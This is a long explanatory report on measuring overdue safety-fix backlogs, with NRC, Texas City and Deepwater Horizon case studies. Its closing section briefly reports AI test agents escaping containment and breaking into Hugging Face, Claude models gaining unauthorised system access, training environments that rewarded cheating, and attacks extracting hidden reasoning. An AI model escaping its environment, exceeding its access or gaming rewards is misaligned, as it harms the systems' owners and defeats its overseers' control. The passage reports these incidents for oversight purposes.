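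The new threshold matters for deferred repairs because most of them involve equipment that still works. If a plant badly mishandled the repair of a degraded but operable pump, the NRC might previously have published a Green finding. Now the main record may be in the plant's own corrective action programme. Crowell argued that this makes an outside check on those programmes more important. The NRC has kept some public record by letting inspectors mention minor violations in their write-ups of trend reviews and follow-ups.

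In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, Marzano (2026) warned that dropping the team inspection while making the other changes could turn a proactive process into a reactive one. King had listed similar drawbacks himself. He wrote that inspectors with fewer hours and smaller teams might miss some hidden faults and take longer to notice the early causes of declining performance.

The NRC staff aim to finish assessing the new programme in December 2028. Marzano asked for a second assessment in December 2029, after the first three-year cycle of team inspections ends. Herrera's memo requires a review of the cumulative effects of the NRC's reforms, but it does not require the 2029 assessment, so the agency may judge the new team inspection before every plant has had one.

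## How to measure a backlog of overdue fixes

NRC inspectors judge open items one at a time, so managers who want to track their plant's whole backlog have to choose their own measures. In the invented register below, the overdue rate can be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on which due date staff use and what they divide by.

| Group | Items | Extensions granted | Total days late against current dates | Total days late against first dates |
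|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not late against either date | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late against the first date only | 8 | 14 | 0 | 720 |
| Late against both dates, after an extension | 2 | 2 | 40 | 210 |
| Late and never extended | 4 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| All open items | 40 | 16 | 90 | 980 |

Six of the 40 open items are past their current due dates, but 14 are past their first due dates. Eight of those 14 are still unfixed but dropped off the overdue list because somebody gave them new dates.

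### Overdue counts and shares

The overdue count is the easiest measure to understand, and a manager can ask about every item in it. But an item one day late adds as much to the count as an item a year late, and a large plant will usually have a higher count than a small one.

The overdue share allows for size:

overdue share = overdue items ÷ open items × 100%

For this register, the share is 15% by current dates and 35% by first dates. The weakness of this measure is that it improves when staff report more problems. If they report 24 new problems and fix nothing, the register has 64 open items, and the share by current dates falls from 15% to 9%.

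Chemical companies have published indicators for the same purpose. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018) is a guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an alliance that the American Institute of Chemical Engineers set up to help companies prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases. The guide's main formula for action items divides the number past due by the number "currently due", which it defines as actions due today or earlier.

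The definition is unclear on whether finished actions count. If they don't, almost every action currently due is also past due, and this register's result is 6 out of 6, or 100%. If finished actions do count, the result depends on how far back the count goes. Suppose 120 actions fell due in the past year and staff have finished 114 of them. The result is then 6 out of 120, or 5%. CCPS also gives a version for actions from hazard analyses that divides by all open actions, which would give 15% here. This last version is the easiest to reproduce because it needs only today's list of open actions.

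All of these measures describe the backlog on a single day, so they miss work that was finished late but before the count. If ten repairs fall due in a month, and staff finish six on time and four a fortnight late, the month-end list may show nothing overdue, while an on-time rate would show 60%. *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015), a guide from the IChemE Safety Centre, an industry-funded group at the Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses this kind of rate for safety-critical equipment. It measures the share of repairs planned for a period that were done by their scheduled date.

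### Lateness against the first and the current date

Average lateness is the total number of days late divided by the number of late items. The register has 6 items that are late by their current due dates, with an average lateness of 90 ÷ 6 = 15 days. It has 14 that are late by their first due dates, with an average of 980 ÷ 14 = 70 days.

The current due date is better for planning next week's work, because it reflects what planners now know about parts, staff and shutdowns. The original due date shows how long the plant has gone without a fix it expected to have by then. Judging staff by the original date can be unfair, since whoever set it may not have known that the job needed a shutdown. A plant should therefore report both. A widening gap between them means that managers are extending dates faster than staff are completing the extended work.

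Many chemical companies count extended items with the overdue ones. For CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, 43 companies reported which indicators they used around 2013. The most common, used by 34 companies, was the number of audit actions that were "past due and/or having approved extension". The same count for hazard analysis actions came second, with 33. This measure gives 14 for the invented register, and nobody can lower it by extending a date. It can also include an item that isn't late, if a manager extends its due date before that date arrives. That seems acceptable, because an early extension still delays the fix.

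### Age and extensions per item

Age is harder to manipulate than lateness because it doesn't depend on a due date. To find the median age, staff sort the open items from youngest to oldest and take the middle value. With 40 items, that is halfway between the ages of the 20th and 21st. The 90th-percentile age in this case is the age of the 36th item, since 90% of the items are that old or younger.

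Suppose the median age of open problems is 75 days and the 90th percentile is 240 days, so four problems have been open for longer than eight months. The median gives little information about those four. Even the 90th percentile would stay the same if the oldest problem were 4,000 days old instead of 400, so a report should also give the age of the oldest problem.

Both figures can also move in misleading directions. The median rises when staff clear a batch of easy new items, because the remaining items are older. If 24 new reports arrive at once, the median drops to the age of the item that was previously the eighth or ninth youngest.

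Age bands are a simple alternative and easy to read. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests listing changes to safety-critical equipment that have been open for 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. A nuclear plant would need longer bands, because many of its repairs have to wait for a refuelling shutdown. A list that stops at 120 days puts a five-month-old item and a five-year-old one in the same band.

Extensions per item is the total number of extensions divided by the number of open items, or 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4 in the register. This average shows whether extensions are becoming more common over time, but not whether they are concentrated in a few items. In the register, 30 items have no extensions, seven have one, two have two, and one has five. To find problem items, it is better to list every item with more than one extension, of which the register has three.

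Neither the number of extensions nor lateness will reveal a generous first date, so a plant needs the ages as well.

### Arrivals, closures and Little's law

Staff can work hard and still fall behind, so a plant also needs to know how many items it opens and closes each month. If it opens 10 and closes 10, the register stays at 40. The average time that an item stays open then follows from Little's law, a theorem about queues:

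L = λW

L is the average number of open items, λ (lambda) is the number that arrive each month, and W is the average number of months from opening to closure. If L is 40 and λ is 10, W is 4 months.

John Little, an operations researcher at MIT, published a proof in 1961. Fifty years later, Little (2011), in *Little’s Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, gave a much shorter one for a period that starts and ends with an empty queue. Suppose somebody counts the open items every day and adds up the daily counts. The total, A, is the number of item-days that all the problems together spent open. Dividing A by the number of days, T, gives the average number of open items. Dividing A by the number of items, N, gives the average time that each one was open. The arrival rate is N ÷ T, and so:

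A ÷ T = (N ÷ T) × (A ÷ N)

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in the backlog, λ is the average rate at which items arrive, and W is the average time an item stays there. It holds because each day an item spends in the backlog adds to both the average backlog size and the average wait. It holds regardless of the order in which staff fix items.

W, the average time from opening an item to closing it, is easy to confuse with the average age of the items still open, which counts only the time since each was opened. If every fix took exactly four months, the items open on a given day would be about two months old on average.

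#### When arrivals rise

Suppose arrivals rise to 14 a month and the plant still closes 10. The register grows by 4 items a month, and after six months it holds 40 + 6 × 4 = 64. If staff deal with items in the order they arrive, a problem reported then will wait about 64 ÷ 10 = 6.4 months.

The overdue count may lag a rise in new fixes because new fixes aren't due yet. If they typically get four months, most of the extra ones can't be overdue until the fifth month, but the gap between arrivals and closures is visible in the first. A plant that reports only one measure of flow should probably report this gap.

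The simple formula may be inaccurate while a backlog is growing. Little also proves an exact version for any finite period, including one that starts with items already in the queue. This version counts those items as arrivals and includes only the waiting that happens within the period. In this example, 40 + 84 = 124 items are open at some time during the six months, or 20.7 per month, and the average number open is 52. The law then gives W = 52 ÷ 20.7, or about 2.5 months, which is the average time an item spent open during those six months. A manager who mistook this for the average time to fix a problem would conclude that the plant was fixing problems faster, when it was falling behind.

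The law also helps check reported figures, because any two of its three quantities determine the third. Suppose a plant with a steady backlog reports 40 open items, 10 arrivals a month and an average of two months to fix a problem. With 10 arrivals a month and a two-month average, only 20 items would be open. Perhaps the average covers only the easy fixes, or staff count the time from when somebody accepts the job instead of when the problem is reported.

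Little shows that the law holds separately for each class of item, so a plant can apply it by severity. Suppose 4 of the 40 items are high severity and 2 such items arrive each month, so they stay open for an average of 2 months. The other 36 are low severity and arrive at 8 a month, so they stay open for an average of 4.5 months. The overall average is still 4 months, but it would be the same if both kinds stayed open for 4 months, which would be a much worse way to run the plant.

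The IChemE Safety Centre recommends tracking how many process safety items are open and how many are newly raised. It wants the number open to stay level or fall and the number raised to rise, on the view that a healthy workforce keeps reporting problems. Meeting both goals requires faster repairs. By Little's law, to hold the register at 40 items with 14 arriving a month, the plant would have to close 14 a month and cut the average time open from 4 months to about 2.9. Managers who encourage reporting without adding people to do the repairs should expect the backlog to grow.

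### Weighting late days by severity

A count of late items says nothing about how serious they are. One way to include severity is to multiply the days that each item is late by a weight, and add up the results:

score = sum of (weight × days late)

Take two registers with six late items each, and give high-severity items a weight of 10 and low-severity items a weight of 1:

| Register | Late items | Calculation | Score |
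|---|---|---|---|
| A | Six low-severity items, each 30 days late | 6 × 30 × 1 | 180 |
| B | Two high-severity items, each 120 days late, and four low-severity items, each 30 days late | 2 × 120 × 10 + 4 × 30 × 1 | 2,520 |

Both plants have the same number of overdue fixes, but B's score is 14 times as high. Most people would agree that B has the bigger problem, but the figure of 14 is much less certain because it depends on the weight. A weight of 10 means that one day's delay on a high-severity fix is as bad as ten days' delay on a low-severity one, and nobody has measured that. B would score 840 with a weight of 3, less than five times as much as A, and 24,120 with a weight of 100, or 134 times as much.

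B scores worse than A with any sensible weights, but other rankings can depend on the weights chosen. A third register with a single high-severity item 20 days late would score 200 with a weight of 10, which is worse than A, but only 100 with a weight of 5, which is better. Somebody who knew both registers could choose the weight to get the ranking they wanted. Whoever publishes the score must therefore publish the weights with it, so that readers can redo the calculation with their own, and should preferably fix the weights before anyone sees the data.

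The multiplication also assumes that the harm from delay grows at a constant rate, so one item 300 days late is as bad as ten similar items 30 days late. This may be roughly right for a missing label, but a corroding pipe could be harmless for 200 days and dangerous for the next 100.

Severity points have a precedent in how chemical companies score accidents. In a worked example from CCPS's 2011 guidance, reprinted in the survey report, a compressor flange fails and releases 10,000 pounds of ethylene. The gas explodes, severely injures three employees and causes $30 million in damage. The fire and explosion score 27 points. The injuries, the chemical release and the effect on the community score 9 each, for a total of 54. The guidance acknowledges that a company could argue for giving the release no points, which would lower the total to 45, because the explosion burned much of the gas. It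 keeps the 9 points because some of the gas may not have burned and the event could have been worse. Publishing the points lets outsiders see what is in dispute and how much it changes the total, though it doesn't prevent such disputes.

A plant with only two late high-severity items doesn't really need a score. It can list both, with how many days late each one is and the interim measures in place. Scores become more useful when hundreds of items are late and nobody can read the whole list.

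#### Categories instead of weights

Canadian nuclear plants report their backlogs in separate categories, which avoids the need for weights. They report quarterly to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the national regulator. CNSC's *REGDOC-3.1.1, Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Plants* lists indicators that include the corrective maintenance backlog, the deficient maintenance backlog, deferrals of preventive maintenance and the preventive maintenance completion ratio. In the nuclear industry, corrective maintenance usually means repairing equipment that has failed, and deficient maintenance means dealing with equipment that is degraded but still works. The leaking valve would probably count as deficient.

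CNSC's two reporting forms, *Corrective Maintenance (CM) Backlog* and *Deficient Maintenance Backlog*, each cover the critical and noncritical backlog at each reactor, for a total of four numbers per reactor. Reporting by reactor lets readers compare sites of different sizes, just as deferrals per aircraft gave a clearer picture of American Airlines than its fleet total did.

With four separate numbers, nobody has to decide how many noncritical jobs equal one critical job. But if a plant's critical backlog falls by 3 and its noncritical backlog rises by 40, a reader can't easily tell whether the plant has improved. The forms also have no set place for ages or due dates, only a space for additional details, so ten critical jobs from last week produce the same entry as ten from two years ago.

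The table of contents of Ontario Power Generation's (OPG's) *2025 nuclear benchmarking report* (2025) groups jobs differently. OPG, which runs the Darlington plant near Toronto, separates critical from noncritical work but combines corrective and deficient jobs. It also counts only "on-line" work, which normally means jobs staff can do while the reactor is running, so the leaking valve, which needs a shutdown, would not be counted. Anyone comparing OPG's figures with another company's would have to check that both exclude shutdown work.

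#### Time with failed equipment

A severity score still depends on due dates, because an item scores nothing until it is late. CCPS suggests a measure that doesn't use due dates, the percentage of a plant's production time during which any safety-critical equipment is in a failed state. If a plant ran for 90 days and at least one such item was broken on 27 of them, the result is 30%. Setting a generous due date or extending it later doesn't improve that figure.

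This is arguably the best measure for the most important equipment, because it tracks the danger directly. Only 7 of the companies in CCPS's survey used it. It requires staff to know when the equipment failed, which they often don't if it sits idle until an emergency. It also ignores equipment that is degraded but still working, and counts two failures on the same day as one.

### Rules to settle before anyone counts

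CCPS expects a good indicator to be repeatable, meaning that different trained people who measure the same thing get the same result. A backlog count is repeatable only if the plant has first written down a few rules for counting.

The register needs one rule for what goes into it. The IChemE Safety Centre includes actions from audits, incident investigations, regulators' demands, risk assessments and hazard reports, but only those with medium to high risk. This filter keeps the count small enough to be useful. However, staff can also lower the count by rating borderline problems as low risk, so the plant should publish how many items it filtered out.

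Items can also move between lists. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's scheme, a temporary departure from a safety standard moves from one count to another when engineers decide to make a permanent change. If the second list measures age from the date of the move, a year-old problem will look new. Each item therefore has to keep its original report date, including when staff close a report and pass the work to the maintenance schedule.

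Another rule concerns who may extend a due date. Xcel's approval table is one model, and the FAA's limits on repeat extensions are a stricter one. The IChemE Safety Centre insists that a maintenance system must not let people change scheduled dates in a way that makes overdue work untraceable. In practice, this means locking the first date and recording each new date beside it, with the reason and the approver's name. The Centre's guide also suggests counting delays that had a proper risk assessment separately from those that didn't. This split is useful because an inspector may worry less about ten assessed delays than about one that nobody assessed.

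The operator must also decide what proves that a fix is complete. As part of refurbishing Darlington, OPG agreed to a long programme of safety improvements and other work. According to CNSC's *Regulatory Oversight Report for Canadian Nuclear Power Generating Sites for 2024*, the programme contained 622 commitments. By December 2024, OPG had completed 571 and the regulator had closed 530. That left 51 open by OPG's count and 92 by the regulator's. Some of these weren't due yet, since the programme runs to 2028.

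The two counts differ by 41 commitments, which OPG considered finished but CNSC had not yet closed. In 2024, OPG completed 71 commitments and CNSC closed 24. A register that counts only the regulator's closures will show a plant as late when the regulator is slow, while one that accepts the plant's word may count poor repairs as finished. Recording both the completion date and the closure date, as CNSC does, solves most of this. For a plant's own fixes, the equivalent dates would be when the mechanic finished and when somebody else checked the result.

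The hardest items to list are those that nobody knows how to fix. Engineers can't give a sensible completion date for a repair they haven't designed, and an item without a date can never be overdue. Suppose 5 of the 26 on-time items in the register have no date for this reason. The overdue share among dated items is then 6 out of 35, or 17%, and the 5 undated problems don't affect it however long they stay unfixed.

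Some problems don't have a chosen fix yet, and inventing a completion date for them would only lead to repeated extensions. It is better to list them separately, each with a date for the next decision, such as choosing between two designs or ending an investigation. If that date passes without a decision, the item is overdue. Its age counts from the original report, even if the investigation restarts. The list should also name the interim measure in place and the person responsible for checking it.

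## Whether backlog counts predict accidents, and what they miss

BP's Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig both had documented backlogs of safety work before they exploded. At the end of 2004, the refinery had closed only a third of the fixes from its incident investigations. In September 2009, an audit of the rig found 390 overdue maintenance jobs. Investigators later blamed the refinery explosion partly on faulty instruments that staff hadn't repaired, but they found no evidence that poor maintenance stopped the rig's main safety device from working.

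### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at the refinery overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed less than 8 feet. The liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum that vented to the open air, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that BP had been measuring its unfinished safety work for years:

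| When | What BP measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Recommendations from hazard studies | 9% still open, some since 1993, and 15% of the open ones overdue |
| 2002 | Closure rate for process safety actions (target 90%) | 95% |
| 2004 | Closure rate for process safety actions (target 90%) | 79% |
| 2004 | Open process safety actions | 20% overdue |
| End of 2004 | Fixes from incident investigations | 33% closed, and 31% in the unit that exploded |

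The last row, which looks the most alarming, gives the share closed, so some of the other 67% may not have been due yet. Nobody could have used it to predict where the explosion would happen, because the unit that exploded was only two percentage points worse than the whole refinery.

The refinery's managers had much more information than closure rates. Three people had died at the site in 2004, and consultants who surveyed the workforce had found an exceptional fear of catastrophe. Eight days before the explosion, a refinery business plan warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

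The board listed the failure to repair faulty equipment before the restart as a contributing cause of the explosion. Managers had identified faults in the tower's level transmitter, its sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye) and a pressure valve, but nobody repaired them. The board didn't think the pressure valve had helped to overfill the tower. These were repairs to equipment, while the 33% covered fixes recommended after earlier incidents. Both are evidence that the refinery put off known work, but they don't show that completing one of those late fixes would have prevented the explosion.

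By BP's own records, one open item, a review of the relief valves through which the liquid escaped, wasn't late when the explosion happened. After a hazard study in 2003, BP had set a deadline of 31 March 2005 for the review, which was about a week after the explosion. Federal rules had required a study of the unit's relief system for many years, so BP was apparently already late under the law.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

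The Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had leased from Transocean, was finishing a well in the Gulf of Mexico when the well blew out on 20 April 2010. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010), BP's lawyer told a federal hearing that a 2009 audit had found "excessive" overdue maintenance, comprising 390 jobs and 3,545 hours of work. Ten people working 12-hour shifts could have done it in about a month.

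Claims Journal (2010), citing a Sunday Times story, reported that the jobs were more than a month late. Some involved the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seabed meant to seal a well in an emergency. The U.S. Coast Guard (2011) devoted an appendix of its report on the disaster to the audit.

BP had an interest in drawing attention to the overdue work because it was arguing with Transocean over who was to blame. The Miami Herald (2010) reported that BP also criticised how the rig's maintenance was managed in its own inquiry.

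The US offshore drilling regulator, BOEMRE, also investigated. Its *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) identifies the failure of the well's cement as a central cause. The blowout preventer should then have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well, but the pipe had buckled, and part of it lay outside the reach of the blades. The pipe jammed between the blades and left a 2.8-inch gap. The investigators found no evidence that deficient maintenance contributed to the preventer's failure.

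The preventer was nevertheless overdue for the major inspection that the industry recommends every three to five years, and BOEMRE found that BP and Transocean had violated the agency's maintenance rules. Five days before the blowout, a BP manager agreed to start the next well without replacing two of the preventer's sealing elements and accepted responsibility on BP's behalf if both failed. He had apparently done little or no analysis of the seals' condition. The investigators didn't find that these seals contributed to the disaster either.

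One possible exception is the battery in one of the preventer's two control units. After the accident, it had too little charge to trigger the blades automatically, and the investigators thought the blades had most likely closed two days late, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered them. But the battery may have run down after the blowout. DNV, which examined the preventer, also thought the pipe had probably been out of position from the moment the well began to flow. If so, blades that closed on the first evening would probably have jammed as well.

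The 390 overdue jobs were good evidence of poor maintenance on the rig, but as far as the investigators could tell, they did not cause the blowout.

### Why accidents alone can't show prediction

Investigators study a site's backlog closely after an explosion, but rarely study the backlogs of sites where nothing happened. This hindsight selection can make an ordinary backlog look like a warning.

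Other BP businesses had similar problems. In 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed the previous year's safety audits of 35 business units. The most common problem, failings in leadership and accountability, appeared in 28 of them. The auditors also reported that leaders weren't paying enough attention to closing safety actions and that maintenance was backlogged. Most of these units presumably didn't go on to have a disaster.

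Investigators can't tell from accidents alone whether large backlogs predict them, because they also need to know what share of all sites have a large backlog. Suppose they look into four explosions and find a large backlog at three of the sites. If only 30% of all sites have a large backlog, the risk of an explosion is seven times as high at those sites as at the others. If 75% of all sites have one, there is no difference in risk.

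Following one site over time avoids some of this difficulty, and Texas City provides a rough example. Between 2002 and 2004, the closure rate for process safety actions fell from 95% to 79%, while leaks and other losses of containment rose 52%, from 399 to 607 a year. Unfinished fixes may have made the refinery more dangerous. But maintenance spending had fallen by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco, so old equipment and a shortage of money could have caused both trends. Staff may also have recorded a larger share of the leaks in 2004 than in 2002. And because Texas City is in the record due to its explosion, a researcher would still want to check for the same two trends at refineries that didn't explode.

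### What a fair test would need

To test whether backlogs predict accidents, researchers would have to measure them the same way at many sites and then compare the sites' later accident records. Neither investigation did this, so they provide only weak evidence on the question.

It is hard to test whether backlog counts predict accidents, mainly because accidents are rare. Suppose that a site with a small backlog has one major accident every 1,000 years on average, and a site with a large backlog has two. A researcher who followed 50 sites of each kind for ten years would expect half an accident in the first group and one in the second. Those numbers are too small to show that the larger backlog doubled the risk.

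Researchers can get more data by counting smaller events such as leaks, since a single refinery can have hundreds a year. This would show whether backlogs predict leaks, but researchers would still have to show that leaks predict explosions. That second link is plausible for a leak of flammable gas, but less so for a drip of cooling water.

Backlogs and recorded leaks could also rise together across sites because of differences in reporting, even if the backlogs did no harm. A site whose staff report everything will have more open items and more recorded leaks than a site whose staff keep quiet. Researchers could reduce this problem by using events that are hard to hide, such as fires that needed the fire brigade. They would also have to allow for the age of each site and the money spent on it.

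Canada's nuclear regulator already collects backlog figures for every reactor on standard forms, which would suit such a study. However, the country has too few reactors for researchers to compare serious accidents, so they would again have to rely on smaller events.

#### Why late maintenance might or might not matter

In theory, late tests should increase risk, because they leave unnoticed failures in place for longer. Suppose an automatic shutdown valve has a 2% chance each year of failing without anyone noticing until the next test. If staff test it every year, a failed valve stays broken for six months on average, so the chance that it won't work when needed is about 1%. If they do each test a year late, the chance is about 2%.

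H2Tools, a hydrogen safety website, describes an unnamed facility that had postponed 65 tests of its automatic safety systems over five years. Six were overdue when somebody checked. The delays invalidated the facility's reliability calculations, which assumed that the tests would happen on schedule. About 50 relief valves whose maintenance the facility had postponed also failed to open properly when tested.

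The failed valves are close to direct evidence that postponing maintenance causes failures, but H2Tools doesn't give the total number of valves whose maintenance was postponed or the failure rate among valves maintained on time. If maintenance had been postponed on 500 valves, 50 failures would be 10%. That would be worrying if only 2% of the other valves failed, but not if 10% did.

Transocean's staff argued that maintenance can itself cause failures. One of them told the BOEMRE investigation that the company had more trouble with some parts of its blowout preventers after taking them apart for inspection than before. Transocean therefore monitored the equipment's condition and did less scheduled dismantling, though it also had a financial reason to keep its rigs working. The argument is reasonable for equipment whose faults show up in monitoring, but weaker for equipment that sits idle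 until an emergency. In 2006 the offshore regulator had named extended use of a Transocean blowout preventer without inspection or maintenance as a contributing cause of a pollution incident.

A backlog can contain some fixes whose delay raises the risk considerably and others whose delay hardly affects it. A plain count gives them equal weight, so it could predict accidents poorly even if some of the fixes are very dangerous to postpone.

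Official support for backlog measures doesn't settle whether they predict accidents. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended a national standard for process safety indicators, and the board treats the closure of safety actions as a useful indicator. It accepted the American Petroleum Institute's standard in October 2022, more than 15 years later. *Board Action Report* (Bouziane, 2022) records that the board considered what the standard covered and who had helped write it. The board did not test whether companies with better scores had fewer accidents.

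### Late work that the count leaves out

A count can also misstate the size of the backlog. The evidence for this problem is better than the evidence on whether counts predict accidents, because auditors can compare the count with the actual work.

Backlog counts can miss work that staff track elsewhere. In another case from H2Tools, a facility counted overdue inspections and tests in its two main maintenance systems. For two years the count was low, and the few late items weren't very old. Auditors then found that the fire chief was keeping his own schedule in an electronic calendar, and that nobody had carried out the annual flow test of the fire pumps for two years. The instrument shop supervisor had a spreadsheet listing ten pieces of test equipment overdue for calibration. Other departments had separate lists for electrical and emergency equipment, with more late or missing tasks. H2Tools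 describes the omission as an innocent mistake. The plant manager was surprised and upset, which suggests that nobody had asked what the count covered because it was low.

Extensions can have the same effect without a private list. The facility that postponed its safety tests had reported for three years that it completed more than 99% of its inspections, tests and preventive maintenance on time. During an internal audit, its safety coordinator found that staff had not done dozens of these tasks, including inspections of pressure vessels, storage tanks and pipes. The maintenance manager had approved extensions, some open for more than a year, and the monthly figure left out every extended task.

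The facility's 99% may have been correct under its own definition. Suppose that 1,000 tasks were due in a year, staff did 935 on time and 5 late, and a manager extended the other 60. The on-time rate is 99.5% (935 of 940) if the extended tasks are excluded and 93.5% (935 of 1,000) if they are included.

Backlog counts miss safety work that never gets a due date. At the Texas City refinery, two safety reviews had relied on the tower's level instruments to prevent overfilling, but the refinery left those instruments off its list of critical equipment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record of any work on the level transmitter in the five years before the explosion, and technicians had no written procedures for testing it. If nobody had scheduled a calibration, the transmitter could be badly wrong without any job being overdue.

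Managers can also reject a fix, which removes it from the backlog or keeps it from entering. In 2002 BP engineers proposed connecting the refinery's open drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour, but the company chose a cheaper option. In 2003 it cancelled work on the unit that was planned as part of another project, after that project's budget had grown from $6 million to $89 million. A list of overdue fixes would not normally include either of these, just as a list at Davis-Besse would have omitted the cancelled request for access holes.

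#### Jobs closed without the work

Closing an item without fixing the problem shortens the backlog but leaves the danger unchanged. Texas City's maintenance software had no step for checking that the work had been done, and staff were authorised to close job orders they hadn't finished. The board doesn't give a figure for how often this happened.

The same software, as BP had set it up, gave technicians no effective way to record what they had repaired or what still needed work. It also produced no reports on equipment that kept failing, such as the tower's high-level alarm. If a technician closed a job but thought the repair might not last, the next person to read the record would have no reason to doubt the repair. Each failure could then look like a new problem, as with the repeated fault on AirAsia flight 8501.

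Recording unfinished jobs as closed was part of a wider habit at the refinery. Consultants described a tendency there to check a box and then forget about the hazard. Staff had ticked off start-up steps that nobody had completed and marked an outdated version of the start-up procedure as current.

### Problems that staff don't report

A problem that nobody reports can't become an overdue item. The open drum at Texas City had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three did not appear in any BP database. Staff recorded the other five as environmental releases, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. The 33% closure rate therefore covered only fixes from incidents BP had investigated. If BP had investigated all eight, it would probably have had more fixes to complete and perhaps a lower closure rate.

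Fear was one reason incidents went unreported. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences". After an internal review in 2004, the head of the refinery had announced a "culture of discipline" and punished employees more often. The policy was aimed at deliberate rule-breaking, not honest mistakes, but many employees told consultants that they felt blamed when they were hurt. After a fire that year, BP's own investigators concluded that the refinery's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes.

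This is evidence that staff feared blame for incidents, which isn't quite the same as hiding problems to keep a backlog small, but the effect on the backlog is similar. If a supervisor has to explain every overdue item to an angry manager, the easiest way to have fewer next month is to write fewer reports.

Staff also stop reporting when nothing happens afterwards. Workers at the refinery told the consultants many stories of pointing out dangerous conditions that then persisted because managers said the unit couldn't shut down.

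A low count can mean that a site fixes problems quickly or that its staff have stopped reporting them. For example, suppose the number of overdue items at a plant falls from 30 to 10 in a year. Repairs have probably improved if staff still file 100 reports a month. But if reports have dropped from 100 a month to 40, the manager should find out why before concluding that repairs have improved.

### How well the defences work

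Companies can check samples of closed items, track the number of reports alongside the number of late fixes, and avoid tying managers' pay to the count. The evidence mostly shows that these defences can expose a misleading count, and it is much harder to show that they prevent accidents.

#### Checking closed items

The evidence best supports checking samples of closed items. When the Department of Transportation's auditors sampled American Airlines' closed cases, they found that FAA inspectors had accepted an inadequate explanation for 92% of the violations. Counting open cases could not have revealed this.

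A small sample of closures can easily miss false ones if they are rare. If 10% of a plant's closures are false and a checker picks 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one false one is about 88%. If 2% are false, the chance is about 33%. A plant should therefore check every closure of its most serious problems and sample the rest. The checker also has to look at the equipment, because rereading the same paperwork may only confirm that somebody marked the work as done.

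Checking closed items won't reveal jobs that staff have extended or kept on another list. Wider audits found such jobs at both H2Tools facilities, but only after the misleading figures had been in use for two or three years. The facility with the 99% result then began counting open extensions and their ages. It also limited how long an extension could last and required the plant manager's approval to postpone work on certain equipment. H2Tools reports that the new count gave a different impression, but not whether staff postponed fewer tasks afterwards.

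Audits didn't help much at Texas City. Auditors criticised the refinery's late safety actions in 2001, 2003 and 2004. The site's director was disappointed that many of the 2003 findings had come up before. That year the auditors recommended that the refinery's leaders treat any overdue safety action as unacceptable, and BP responded with a programme that focused largely on workers' behaviour. The 2004 audit still found that a fifth of open process safety actions were overdue.

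#### Watching the number of reports

Tracking the number of reports alongside lateness takes little effort, and a sudden fall in reports is a good reason to ask questions. But a rise, such as the one from 399 to 607 leaks at Texas City, can mean either that staff are more willing to report or that more is going wrong, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

A better check is to compare reports with automatic records. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the Texas City tower rose above the range of the level transmitter during more than three-quarters of start-ups. In nearly half, it stayed there for over an hour. The computer system had kept the readings, but operators didn't report the deviations and managers didn't review them. Comparing these readings with the operators' reports would have shown that operators treated a dangerous condition as normal. The investigators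 made this comparison only after the explosion, so it shows what the method could have found. The method works only for problems that are recorded automatically.

#### Keeping pay away from the count

The argument for separating pay from the count is that a manager who earns a bonus for having few late items has a reason to extend dates, close items early and discourage reports. At Texas City, however, bonuses apparently led people to close more actions. BP removed the closure of process safety actions from the refinery's bonus formula in 2003, and the process safety manager said the closure rate had fallen since then.

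The 95% closure rate in 2002 may have included actions that staff closed on paper without fixing the problem, and the later fall may partly reflect more honest record-keeping. The figures don't come with a check of the closed actions from that period, so the change in bonuses shows that pay affected the closure rate but not that it affected safety.

Removing one measure from the formula also left managers a financial reason to focus on the others. For 2003 and 2004, the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. In July 2004 the refinery reported its best rate ever, and BP increased the site's bonuses even though three people died there that year. Senior executives considered intervening further there but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

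A company could keep some of the incentive by rewarding managers only for closures that an independent checker has confirmed, and by choosing which closures to check after managers have made them. That would make false closures riskier, though managers could still gain by discouraging reports. BP tried a simpler approach in March 2005, when it added the closure of process safety actions to the refinery's performance goals. The explosion followed too soon for anyone to learn whether this would have helped.

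## What overdue counts could reveal at AI developers

After a serious incident, AI developers sometimes publish a list of promised safety fixes, but they rarely include due dates. Outsiders can therefore see part of a developer's backlog but cannot tell how much of it is late.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In late August, each company gave a detailed list of what it was doing to prevent a repeat.

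### Work that could have a due date

A register of safety fixes at an AI developer could cover at least six kinds of item:

- Follow-up actions after an incident, such as OpenAI's plan to restrict its research computers' access to the internet.
- Defects that staff find in tests and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during one review, staff flagged over 10% of the practice environments in use for training its models. The problems ranged from broken tasks to scoring that rewarded cheating.
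- Weaknesses that testers find in safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, automated attackers trying to extract a model's hidden reasoning had an average success rate of 54% against GPT-6 Astra.
- Security gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that lasted eleven months, until April 2026.
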